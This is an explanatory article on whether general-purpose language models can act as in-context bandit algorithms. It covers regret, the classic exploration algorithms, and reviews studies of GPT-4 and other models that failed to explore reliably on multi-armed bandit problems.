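# Can general-purpose language models act as reinforcement learning algorithms, and what do their failures imply for agents?

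## What would it mean for a language model to be a reinforcement learning algorithm?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning from the results of one's own actions. A program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and uses the record of past actions and rewards to choose better later. It has to gather its own examples, whereas a supervised learning program receives a finished set with the right answers attached. It also learns nothing about the actions it doesn't try. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to one treatment but never sees what the other treatments would have done.

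A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 acquired their abilities from a huge body of text and from training to follow instructions, rather than from practice at any one decision problem. One can still present a decision problem in the prompt by describing the options, listing the choices and rewards so far, and asking for the next choice. The result is then added to the list and the model is asked again. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same throughout. If its choices improve as the list grows, the model is learning from the results in its prompt, as a reinforcement learning algorithm learns from its data. Testing this requires a precise problem, a measure of performance, and algorithms to compare against.

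### Bandits, contexts and states

The simplest reinforcement learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler's choice among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an algorithm that picks one of $K$ options, called arms, in each of $T$ rounds and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards, which the algorithm does not know. In the Bernoulli version, the reward is always 1 or 0, so the mean, which is the chance of a 1, fully describes an arm. A news site choosing which headline to show faces this kind of problem, with headlines as arms and clicks as rewards.

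The algorithm has to balance two conflicting aims. Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on the data so far, and exploration means choosing an arm to learn about it, even though this may reduce reward in the short term. An algorithm that only exploits may settle on a mediocre arm because it hasn't tried a better one enough times to recognize it. Pure exploration would show which arm is best, but the algorithm would never use that knowledge to earn more reward.

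In a contextual bandit, the algorithm sees some information, called the context, before each choice, and the best arm depends on it. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of online advertising, where the context is the web page the user is reading and the arms are the advertisements. An advertisement that does well on one page may do badly on another, so the goal is to learn a policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context. The algorithm's choices affect its rewards but not which context comes next.

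A Markov decision process drops that last restriction. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a contextual bandit whose context changes with the actions taken. In a maze, for example, turning left may earn nothing now and still be the right move because of where it leads, so the learner has to plan ahead as well as explore.

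Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, name three capabilities that a decision-making agent needs: generalization, exploration and planning. A plain bandit problem tests only exploration. It is a Markov decision process with a single state, so a learner that fails on bandits fails on part of the general problem of solving Markov decision processes. Success on bandits shows much less, because bandits don't test planning.

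### An algorithm is a map from histories to actions

Write the history before round $t$ as

$$h_t = (a_1, r_1, a_2, r_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),$$

where $a_i$ is the action in round $i$ and $r_i$ the reward that followed. An online reinforcement learning algorithm is then a rule $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ that turns any such history into a probability for each action. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, use this definition, and it leaves open how the rule works inside. It may be three lines of arithmetic or a neural network. It need not involve chance either: a deterministic rule simply gives one action a probability of 1.

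A language model fits the definition once there is a rule for turning the history into text. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) does this with a rendering function, which converts each past attempt and its reward into part of the prompt. Together, the rendering function and the model with its fixed weights give a probability for each next action. Any language model with a prompt template is therefore formally a reinforcement learning algorithm, but so is the rule "always choose arm 1". Meeting the definition shows very little by itself. The important question is how well the algorithm maps histories to action probabilities.

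### Regret

The usual measure of a bandit algorithm's quality is regret, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. If $\mu(a)$ is the mean of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ the mean of the best arm, Slivkins defines regret after $T$ rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \, T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, also write expected regret as a sum over arms, which is often easier to think with. Each arm $k$ contributes the gap $\Delta_k$ between the best mean and its own mean, times the expected number of times it is pulled. Take two arms with means 0.6 and 0.4. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret, so an algorithm that pulls it 50 times has a regret of 10, whatever rewards it happened to receive.

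Some regret is unavoidable, because the algorithm must try the bad arms to learn that they are bad. A good algorithm can stop pulling them once it has learned this. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, which is 25 for a gap of 0.2. A longer horizon requires more confidence, which multiplies this by a factor of about $\log T$. Each pull of the bad arm adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the arm adds roughly $\log T / \Delta$ in total. If the regret grows in proportion to $T$ instead, the algorithm is still pulling bad arms as often in round one million as in round one hundred.

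Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies linear regret by 1,000, regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$ by 100, regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ by about 32, and regret that grows as $\log T$ by 2.

Slivkins proves that for any bandit algorithm, any number of arms and any horizon, there is a problem on which expected regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$. (The logarithmic rate above is compatible with this because it holds for a fixed gap, while in the worst case the gap shrinks as the horizon grows.) The bound applies to anything that maps histories to actions, including a language model. Getting around it requires knowledge from outside the history. If the arms are drugs with familiar names, a model may have a good idea of the answer before the first pull, and low regret then reflects what it already knew rather than how it learns.

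### Four algorithms on one history

Suppose an algorithm has played ten rounds with two arms. It chose arm A eight times and received five rewards, an average of 0.625. It chose arm B twice and received one reward, an average of 0.5. Four standard rules respond to this history differently.

Greedy picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Epsilon-greedy does the same, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an arm uniformly at random.

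UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds to each average a bonus for uncertainty and picks the arm with the largest total:

$$\text{index}(a) = \bar{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$ and $n_a$ the number of times the algorithm has chosen it. In the theory $C$ is of order $\log T$ (Slivkins uses $2 \log T$), which makes the bonus large enough that the true mean very rarely lies above the total. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set $C = 1$, which works well in practice, and the example below does too.

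Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the largest draw. If every mean between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after $s$ successes and $f$ failures an arm's distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. This is a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the data accumulate.

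| Rule | Value for arm A | Value for arm B | Probability of choosing B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.625 | 0.5 | 5% |
| UCB, $C = 1$ | 0.625 + 0.354 = 0.979 | 0.5 + 0.707 = 1.207 | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | a draw from Beta(6, 4) | a draw from Beta(2, 2) | 4/11, about 36% |

UCB is certain to choose B here, but it corrects that choice if B does badly. If B's next reward is 0, its average falls to 0.333 and its bonus to 0.577. The total of 0.911 is below A's 0.979, so UCB goes back to A. UCB can choose an arm because it has done well or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and the second reason gets weaker with each further trial.

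Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling both explore at random, but they divide their exploration among the arms differently. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares them on three arms. The first two have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five trials with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might well be better. Epsilon-greedy explores the second and third arms equally often, so it wastes half of the exploration it gives them. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data, which is about 0.82 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.18 for the third.

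This explains why their guarantees rank as they do. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues summarize, epsilon-greedy with a well-chosen $\varepsilon$ has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, while UCB and Thompson sampling achieve $\sqrt{KT \log T}$, close to the best possible. Greedy has no such guarantee.

### Why Greedy fails

Take two Bernoulli arms again, a good one with mean 0.6 and a bad one with mean 0.4, and let Greedy start by trying each once. The good arm pays 0 with probability 0.4. The bad arm pays 1 with probability 0.4. Both happen together with probability

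$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16.$$

From then on, the good arm has an average of 0 and the bad arm has an average above 0. The bad arm's average will drift down towards 0.4, but it can never reach 0 because that arm has given a reward at least once. The good arm's average stays at 0 because Greedy never pulls it again. Greedy therefore loses 0.2 in expected reward in every remaining round. Averaged over all runs, the loss is at least $0.16 \times 0.2 = 0.032$ per round, or 32 per thousand rounds, so the regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

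The 0.16 figure is a lower bound. Both arms return 0 at first with probability 0.24. If Greedy then breaks ties at random, it permanently chooses whichever arm first returns a reward. In 40% of those cases that is the bad arm, which raises the total to about 0.26. This total excludes runs where the good arm starts well but then returns a series of 0s.

More arms make it worse. With one arm at 0.6 and four at 0.4, Greedy gets stuck right away if the good arm pays 0 and at least one of the other four pays 1:

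$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 0.35.$$

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated Greedy on exactly this problem a thousand times, with 100 rounds per run. In 48% of the runs, it never chose the best arm in the second half. This is higher than 35% because of ties and bad luck after the first pulls.

A longer initial trial period reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general results on Greedy's failure, which cover any number of initial samples. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that even when the arms are related, so that pulling one gives information about another, Greedy still has a constant probability on some problems of sticking to a decoy arm forever. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback. If the rewards of all arms were visible in every round, Greedy would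 be an ordinary and sound statistical procedure, because new data would correct the good arm's average even when no one chose that arm.

Greedy does well on some problems, though. Jedor and colleagues point out that with means of 0.9 and 0.1, the immediate failure has a probability of only 0.01, and in 81% of runs Greedy has no regret after the initial pulls. They also show that it can beat UCB when there are many arms and few rounds, since one of many good arms is likely to start well while UCB is still trying each arm for the first time. A language model that does well on an easy bandit may therefore be exploring skilfully or just acting greedily, and total reward over a short run is often not enough to distinguish the two.

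### Four things people mean by it

The statement that a language model "can do reinforcement learning" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

On one reading, the model itself chooses each action. It receives the history in its prompt and outputs the name of an arm, and no other program decides when to explore. Here, the model takes the place of UCB or Thompson sampling.

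A more modest claim is that the model performs one step inside a conventional algorithm. Foster and Rakhlin describe a general way to build decision-making algorithms from two parts: an estimator that predicts rewards and an exploration rule that uses those predictions to choose actions. The estimator can be almost any machine learning model. For example, a news site could use a language model to estimate how likely a reader is to click each of five headlines, and a few lines of ordinary code to explore by choosing which headline to show. Because the code handles exploration, low regret would not show that the language model can explore.

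A language model can also write the algorithm as code. UCB takes about a dozen lines of Python and is standard in textbooks on bandits, so a model that writes a correct version has shown that it knows the subject and can program to some extent. Once the program is running, it chooses the arms without the model. A correct program therefore doesn't show whether the model would choose the same arms if it had to do so directly from the history.

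Finally, a model may behave like a reinforcement learning algorithm because someone trained it to. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes one such method, algorithm distillation, which records the full histories of a learning algorithm as it improves and trains a model to continue similar histories. Lin and colleagues instead start from an existing language model and train it on repeated attempts at games. Results like these show that this type of neural network can implement a reinforcement learning algorithm, but not that ordinary training on text produces one.

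The main question is whether the first claim, that the model itself chooses, holds for general-purpose models with no training for the task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues phrase it as "Do contemporary LLMs [large language models] exhibit the capability to explore in-context?" The first claim is the most demanding of the four to make about a model as released, because neither outside code nor special training can make up for what the model lacks.

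### Learning inside the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown a few English words with their French translations will continue the pattern when given another English word. The term became common with GPT-3 in 2020. In most studies, a person supplies the correct answers used as examples, which makes this a form of supervised learning. In-context reinforcement learning replaces those examples with the model's own past actions and the rewards they earned. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights, which requires backward passes that *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls expensive. In the in-context version, all the learning has to happen in the forward pass, the computation that produces an answer.

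Run and Ding also require that the model use evidence in its prompt to change its later decisions in a direction that suits the task; merely reacting to the prompt is not enough. One could check this by swapping the rewards of two arms throughout the history. If the model's next choice stays the same regardless of the history, it is following a fixed bias, perhaps toward the first arm listed. Their definition does include models that have had special training, however, so a paper may report in-context reinforcement learning without providing evidence about models as released.

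Most language models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. This matters for a bandit because a model that must reply with just the name of an arm has to do any counting and averaging internally. If it can write first, it can write down the averages, compare them, and note that one arm has been tried only twice. It could even write down the UCB formula and calculate the result step by step. The model would still be choosing for itself, since each action comes from its own reading of the history. If it instead passes the formula to a program that runs it, that counts as writing the algorithm.

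The format of the history can also affect how much of the algorithm the model has to carry out itself. A raw history lists every choice and reward in order, while a summarized history gives only a count and an average reward for each arm. For a Bernoulli bandit, the summary loses nothing relevant, because all four rules above use only those numbers. An algorithm in code would make the same choices from either history, but a language model might not. If the model does well only with the summary, then whoever wrote the summary has carried out part of the algorithm.

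## How did general-purpose models do on simple bandit problems?

The earliest tests gave encouraging results, but a model could do well on them with very little exploration. They used two arms, and they either ran for very few rounds or had arms that were easy to tell apart. In March 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried a harder problem, with five arms whose average rewards were closer together, and almost every combination of model and prompt failed.

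### Early tests with two arms

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a story about a gambler who visits casinos with two slot machines each. Each casino lasted ten trials, and the prompt could hold the records of up to five consecutive casinos. In the first casino, GPT-3 stopped improving after about four trials and did worse than both Greedy and UCB. After four casinos, it did as well as Greedy and slightly worse than UCB.

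Some of the improvement came from learning what scores to expect. Before the first casino, GPT-3 predicted an average reward of 545 points, although the true averages centred on zero. By the end, its predictions averaged 6.5. Coda-Forno and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to GPT-3's choices to see how much weight it gave to each machine's estimated value and to the uncertainty of that estimate. UCB's bonus gives uncertainty a positive weight, but GPT-3's weight was negative, so it tended to avoid the machine it knew less about. This aversion weakened slightly over the casinos, but GPT-3's greediness changed more, increasing over the same period. Greedy play does well when there are only ten trials, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that ten are too few to tell Greedy apart from UCB.

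*SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as agents on six games, including a two-armed bandit. The bandit game lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt included the whole history and asked the model to think step by step. The score was the number of times the model picked the better machine, relative to human players. GPT-4 scored 1.00, the older text-davinci-003 scored 1.04, Anthropic's Claude scored 0.72 and Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.50.

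GPT-4 matched people, but the problem was very easy. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the two machines' chances of paying out differed by 0.6. If the chances were 0.8 and 0.2, for example, Greedy would get stuck on the worse machine after its first two pulls in only 4% of runs (0.2 × 0.2), when the better machine failed to pay and the worse one paid. A model could therefore score as well as people with little or no tendency to explore.

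### A harder problem and 32 prompts

The main problem in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study, which they call the hard instance, has five arms, one with a mean reward of 0.6 and four with 0.4. Greedy lost the best arm in 48% of simulated runs on this problem. Their easy instance has four arms, one with a mean reward of 0.75 and three with 0.25. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

The experiments used three models: the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Five yes-or-no choices about how to write the prompt gave 32 designs.

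| Choice | Basic prompt | Alternative | Why the alternative might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Pressing colored buttons | Showing advertisements to website visitors | Recommendation is a common use of bandit algorithms, so the story might call up what the model knows about them |
| Framing | Neutral | A hint that the task calls for exploration | It might do the same more directly |
| History | Raw | Summarized | The model may get the arithmetic wrong, or not realize that it should average |
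| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm | The model may know good probabilities but be bad at drawing from them |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Chain of thought | It helps on many other tasks |

They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, so any exploration has to come from how it responds to the history, while at temperature 1 some may come from chance. When the model gave a probability for each arm, a program used those probabilities to pick an arm at random, and the temperature stayed at 0. In all, there were 48 configurations for each model. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the prompt asked for it only at the start, so they added a version for that model that repeats the request at the end.

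Each round of each run takes a separate query, so twenty runs of 100 rounds take 2,000 queries for one configuration on one problem. The full set for GPT-3.5 took about 200,000. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much per query, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose ten representative configurations and ran each ten times on the hard instance. They used nearly half of GPT-4's roughly 50,000 queries for four longer tests of 200 rounds. UCB, Thompson sampling and Greedy take almost no computation to simulate, so the researchers ran each 1,000 times.

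### Why reward was not enough

Average reward per round, the obvious measure of performance, is noisy on the hard instance. Its expected value is 0.6 for a player who always picks the best arm and 0.4 for one who never does. Chance alone typically moves the average of 100 rewards by about 0.05, a quarter of the 0.2 difference between those players.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescale the reward so that 0 means never picking the best arm and 1 means always picking it. Over 1,000 runs, the median was 0.55 for UCB, 0.47 for Thompson sampling and 0.40 for Greedy. With ten runs, noise in the rewards alone gives the mean a standard error of about 0.08 on this scale, more than the difference between Thompson sampling and Greedy.

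The median can also be misleading. In many configurations, the model settled on the best arm almost at once in some runs and hardly ever chose it in others. If slightly more than half of the runs go well, the median looks excellent regardless of how badly the others go. A careful algorithm scores lower on this measure over 100 rounds because it is still spending some of them exploring.

So they looked for signs of trouble that would show up in a few short runs and would persist in longer ones. The first is the suffix failure. For a run $R$ of $T$ rounds,

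$$\text{SuffFail}(t, R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the best arm is never chosen in rounds } t \text{ to } T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The suffix failure frequency at $t$ is the fraction of runs in which the model never chose the best arm from round $t$ onward. The main results use $t = T/2$, so a frequency of 50% means that in half of the runs the model never chose the best arm in the second half. In those runs the model is stuck the way Greedy gets stuck, so more rounds are unlikely to help.

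Choosing at random would pass this test perfectly, so a second measure has to catch models that never make up their minds. Let $f_a(t,R)$ be the fraction of the first $t$ rounds in which the model chose arm $a$. MinFrac is the smallest of these fractions, averaged over runs:

$$\text{MinFrac}(t) = \operatorname{mean}_R \; \min_a f_a(t, R).$$

MinFrac, the fraction of rounds in which a model chooses its least-used arm, can't exceed $1/K$ with $K$ arms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore report $K \cdot \text{MinFrac}$, which is 1 when a model chooses all arms equally often. Purely random choice among five arms gives about three quarters at 100 rounds, because some arm is chosen less often by chance. A model shows uniform-like failure when its value stays well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling and does not fall over the rounds, though no fixed threshold separates this failure from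 success.

A good algorithm has to score low on both measures. Epsilon-greedy shows why both are necessary, because it has suffix failures when $\varepsilon$ is small and chooses too evenly among the arms when $\varepsilon$ is large.

### What happened on the hard instance

The table shows Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results for GPT-4 over 100 rounds. "Greedy rounds" are rounds when the player chose an arm with the best average so far.

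| Player | Median reward (rescaled) | Suffix failures | K·MinFrac | Greedy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| Basic, answer as probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Basic + chain of thought | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
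| Basic + summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Basic + hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% |
| The same, answer as probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| The same, one arm, with the request to reason repeated | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of ten runs, meaning it never chose the best arm in the second half of the run. Changing one feature of the prompt at a time never brought the suffix failure rate below 40% as long as GPT-4 still had to name a single arm. Asking for a probability for each arm eliminated suffix failures, but GPT-4 then tended to choose all the arms about equally often. In 200-round tests of this format, K·MinFrac (the least-chosen arm's share of rounds, multiplied by the number of arms) did not fall over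 time, and GPT-4 earned clearly less reward than standard algorithms.

Only the configuration in the last row avoided both failures. Its median reward was 0.47, the same as Thompson sampling's, but four failing configurations had medians between 0.60 and 0.70. Ranking the prompts by median reward would therefore put the basic prompt above the one that got the model to explore properly.

This ranking would have been a mistake, as a longer test showed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt 20 times, for 500 rounds each. More than 60% of the runs ended in suffix failure, and the average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

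The other two models did worse. Llama 2's suffix failure rate ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-3.5 avoided suffix failures in two buttons configurations, both at temperature 1, but there it chose the arms too evenly. Neither model succeeded with the combination of hint, summary and chain of thought. GPT-3.5 failed in 17 of 20 runs with it and Llama 2 in all ten, and both chose the arm with the best average in every round. Neither needed the repeated request to make it reason. Either the weaker models lacked the ability that the successful prompt brought out in GPT-4, or they needed a differently worded prompt.

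Changing the story could turn one kind of failure into the other. When GPT-3.5 was shown a summary and gave probabilities without reasoning first, its K·MinFrac was 0.52 in the button story, a clear uniform-like failure. In the advertisement story it was 0, and the model had suffix failures in 70% of runs. The rewards followed the same rules in both stories, so an algorithm written in code would have behaved the same way in each.

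On the easy instance, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in the buttons story with any of the nine prompts tried, which fits the good scores in *SmartPlay*. But each prompt had only three runs, and Greedy, which fails there 19% of the time, would have no failures in three runs about half the time. Most of the GPT-4 configurations behaved almost exactly like Greedy, choosing the leading arm in over 90% of rounds. Greedy had the highest median reward of the three standard algorithms on this problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore don't count these results as good evidence of exploration, though they note that very little exploration seems to be enough when the arms differ so much.

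### The prompt that worked

The successful prompt for the buttons story contains only a very small hint. The neutral version opens by placing the model in a room with five buttons, while the successful prompt printed in the study opens with "You are a bandit algorithm". It then gives the number of presses and average reward for each button, and asks the model to think step by step both before and after these data. The model, run at temperature 0, then names one button.

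Ten runs without a suffix failure are weak evidence of success, since a prompt that fails a quarter of the time would get through ten runs without failing about one time in eighteen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran this prompt 40 more times, for 200 rounds each, and did the same with a version that differed only in using the raw history.

| Player, 200 rounds | Median reward (rescaled) | Suffix failures | K·MinFrac | Greedy rounds |
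|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.59 | 0% | 0.23 | 66% |
| UCB | 0.70 | 2% | 0.12 | 81% |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 47% | 0.03 | 100% |
| GPT-4, summarized history | 0.54 | 3% | 0.29 | 68% |
| GPT-4, raw history | 0.65 | 12% | 0.11 | 75% |

With the summary, GPT-4 behaved much like Thompson sampling. It switched arms often, and in almost every run it slowly came to choose the best arm more often. With the raw history, it looked more like UCB, except that in some runs it stopped choosing the best arm for good.

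The study's main conclusion, that GPT-4 needed its history summarized for it, depends heavily on the difference between one failure in 40 runs with the summary (3%) and five in 40 with the raw history (12%). If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the evidence that the summary fixed the problem is only suggestive. The evidence that GPT-4 with the raw history did worse than UCB, a standard algorithm, is much stronger. At UCB's failure rate of 2%, five or more failures in 40 runs would happen about once in a thousand tries. GPT-4 with the raw history also did far better than Greedy, so most of the improvement over the basic prompt remained without the summary.

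Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two readings of the success. The favorable one is that GPT-4 could already explore and only needed the right prompt. The unfavorable one is that it relied on a summary of the history, which is easy to produce for a five-armed bandit. In a contextual bandit with many contexts, each pair of context and arm may occur only once or twice, so a list of averages is barely shorter than the history. Someone would have to decide how to pool the data, for instance by fitting a regression and putting its output in the prompt. That person would be doing a large part of the algorithm design for the model.

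### Were the models too greedy or too uniform?

Too much exploitation may not fully explain GPT-4's suffix failures. In the 100-round results, GPT-4 with the basic prompt chose the arm with the best average so far in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling, and still had suffix failures in half of its runs. It tended to stay with one arm for many rounds in a row, often when another arm had a better average.

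To look at single choices, Krishnamurthy and colleagues generated 50 histories with each of random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling on the hard instance. They showed each 30-round history to GPT-3.5, asked for one choice, and recorded how often the model picked the arm with the best average and how often it picked the one tried least. They also ran UCB and Thompson sampling on the same histories.

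With only the summary added, GPT-3.5 picked the leading arm 82% to 94% of the time, which looks too greedy. With only the hint added, it picked the leading arm about 20% of the time and often chose the least-tried arm, which looks too uniform. With the basic prompt and the chain-of-thought prompt, its choices fell within the range of the two good algorithms, even though it had suffix failures in 50% and 80% of its full runs, respectively.

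No single rate of exploration is correct. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of the random histories but in only 9% of the histories it had produced itself. In a random history, an arm may have few trials by chance, so UCB tries it. After 30 rounds of UCB's own choices, the least-tried arm usually has few trials because it did badly. We also can't tell from one choice whether the model would ever return to an arm it has passed over, which determines whether a run ends in suffix failure. In the published version of their study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues present this difficulty as a finding in its own right. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model* (2025) later tested exploitation and exploration separately.

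### A concurrent test of regret

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, reached much more favorable conclusions in the same month, mostly because they asked a different question. In their main experiments, the model sees the loss for every action after each round, including the actions it didn't choose, so it doesn't need to explore. The task is difficult because the losses don't have to come from fixed distributions and may even depend on what the model does. Regret here is the difference between the model's total loss and that of the best single action in hindsight.

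GPT-4's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds on most of the loss sequences tested, including random ones and ones with a steady or periodic trend. It sometimes beat standard algorithms for this setting. Results were similar when several models played repeated games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, against each other. In their explanations, the models often described adding up or averaging past results and choosing with some randomness, which are also the main parts of the standard algorithms.

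Park and colleagues also found simple loss sequences on which GPT-4 did poorly. In one of them there are two actions, and in each round the action the model gives the higher probability has a loss of 10 while the other has a loss of 0. A model that puts 70% on one of the actions in each round has an expected loss of 7 per round. The two actions' losses always sum to 10, so the better fixed action averages at most 5 per round. The model's regret therefore grows by at least 2 per round on average, and it can avoid this only by keeping its probabilities nearly even. They could not rule out that GPT-4's regret grew linearly on this sequence.

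One of their results shows a limit of summarizing the history. In a 500-round sequence, the action with the lower loss alternated for a while and then stayed the same. Given the raw history, GPT-4 detected the pattern and did better than it would have by choosing any single action every round. Given only the total loss of each action, it did much worse than the standard algorithms. Totals and averages discard the order of events, which is harmless in a Bernoulli bandit, whose arms never change, but hurts performance when the order carries information.

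In an October 2024 revision, Park and colleagues also ran the hard instance with ordinary bandit feedback and a prompt that asked for reasoning and probabilities. A program first converted each result into loss estimates for all five arms. It divided the observed loss by the model's probability of choosing that arm, and entered zero for the other arms. For example, if the model picks an arm a quarter of the time, the program multiplies that arm's observed loss by four. This weighting makes the estimates correct on average.

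| Model and history | Median reward (rescaled) | Suffix failures | K·MinFrac |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reweighted | 0.46 | 0% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, not reweighted | 0.46 | 0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, reweighted | 0.475 | 0% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, not reweighted | 0.455 | 20% | 0.09 |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider this consistent with their own result, since the models in both studies explored well once a program had prepared the history. Reweighting fixed a real problem for GPT-4o, which is newer than any model in their study. Its benefit for GPT-4 is less clear. GPT-4 earned the same reward with and without reweighting. Park and colleagues call its behavior without reweighting a uniform-like failure because its K·MinFrac was 0.38, but the successful prompt of Krishnamurthy and colleagues scored 0.33. Over 100 rounds, those scores correspond to choosing the least popular arm 7.6 and 6.6 times.

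### How well the conclusions hold up

The failures are better established than the success. Ten runs per prompt are enough to show that the basic prompt was bad, because at UCB's failure rate, the chance of five or more suffix failures in ten runs is less than one in a million. But ten runs are too few to rank the prompts. For example, the failure rate with hint, summary and chain of thought dropped from 30% to 0% when the prompt repeated the request to reason, a difference of three runs.

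The two proxy measures have a similar weakness. The 500-round test confirmed that suffix failures lead to lost reward, and the 200-round tests confirmed the same for uniform-like failures. There is no corresponding check for the successful prompt, which nobody in the study ran for more than 200 rounds. Its median reward was above Greedy's at 100 rounds (0.47 against 0.40) but slightly below it at 200 (0.54 against 0.60), so the rewards don't show a lasting advantage. The claim that it would keep converging on the best arm rests on its close resemblance to Thompson sampling.

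The 32 prompt designs are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and GPT-4 was tested on only some of them. The successful prompt was never tried with the advertising story. Better prompts may well have existed, and later researchers did find some that helped. This weakens any claim that GPT-4 could not explore, but it does much less to weaken the claim that GPT-4 did not explore reliably. A user would have had to know which prompt to write, and choosing by median reward over 100 rounds would have led them to the wrong one.

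The most serious limitation for anyone applying these results now is that all three models date from 2023. Researchers have continued to test newer models on small bandit problems. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, with people and UCB on problems with two and four arms, and includes runs from 2026. GPT-5 models are now nearly perfect at picking the best arm from a given bandit history, so the failure rates measured on GPT-4 can't be used to estimate how often a current model would fail.

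## Which changes to the prompt help, and where do they stop working?

GPT-4 succeeded with only one prompt, which combined a hint, a request to reason, and a table of counts and averages computed by a program. Later fixes also don't change the model's weights, but they differ in how much of the work they move from the model to ordinary code. The model deserves less credit for a good result when code does more of the work.

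### Doing more of the arithmetic for the model

In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) built BanditBench, a larger set of tests. It has 16 plain bandit problems, with five or 20 arms, two kinds of reward, two levels of difficulty, and arms named either with meaningless codes or as items of clothing. It also has two contextual problems, in which the model recommends one of 10 or 30 films to a different user in each round. They tested four Google models, the small Gemma 2B and 9B and the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, running each 30 times on every problem.

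They compared three ways of presenting the history. The table shows each one for the earlier ten-round example, in which arm B gave one reward in two tries. The UCB bonus uses $C = 1$.

| Format | What the prompt shows about arm B | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Both tries, somewhere in a list of ten rounds | Count, average, allow for uncertainty, choose |
| Summarized history | 2 tries, average 0.5 | Allow for uncertainty, choose |
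| Algorithm-guided support | The same, plus a value of 0.5 and an exploration bonus of 0.707 | Add two numbers for each arm and pick the largest total |

Nie and colleagues score each combination of model and method by its win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons with other combinations that it wins. It wins a comparison on a problem if its total reward is higher by a statistically significant margin.

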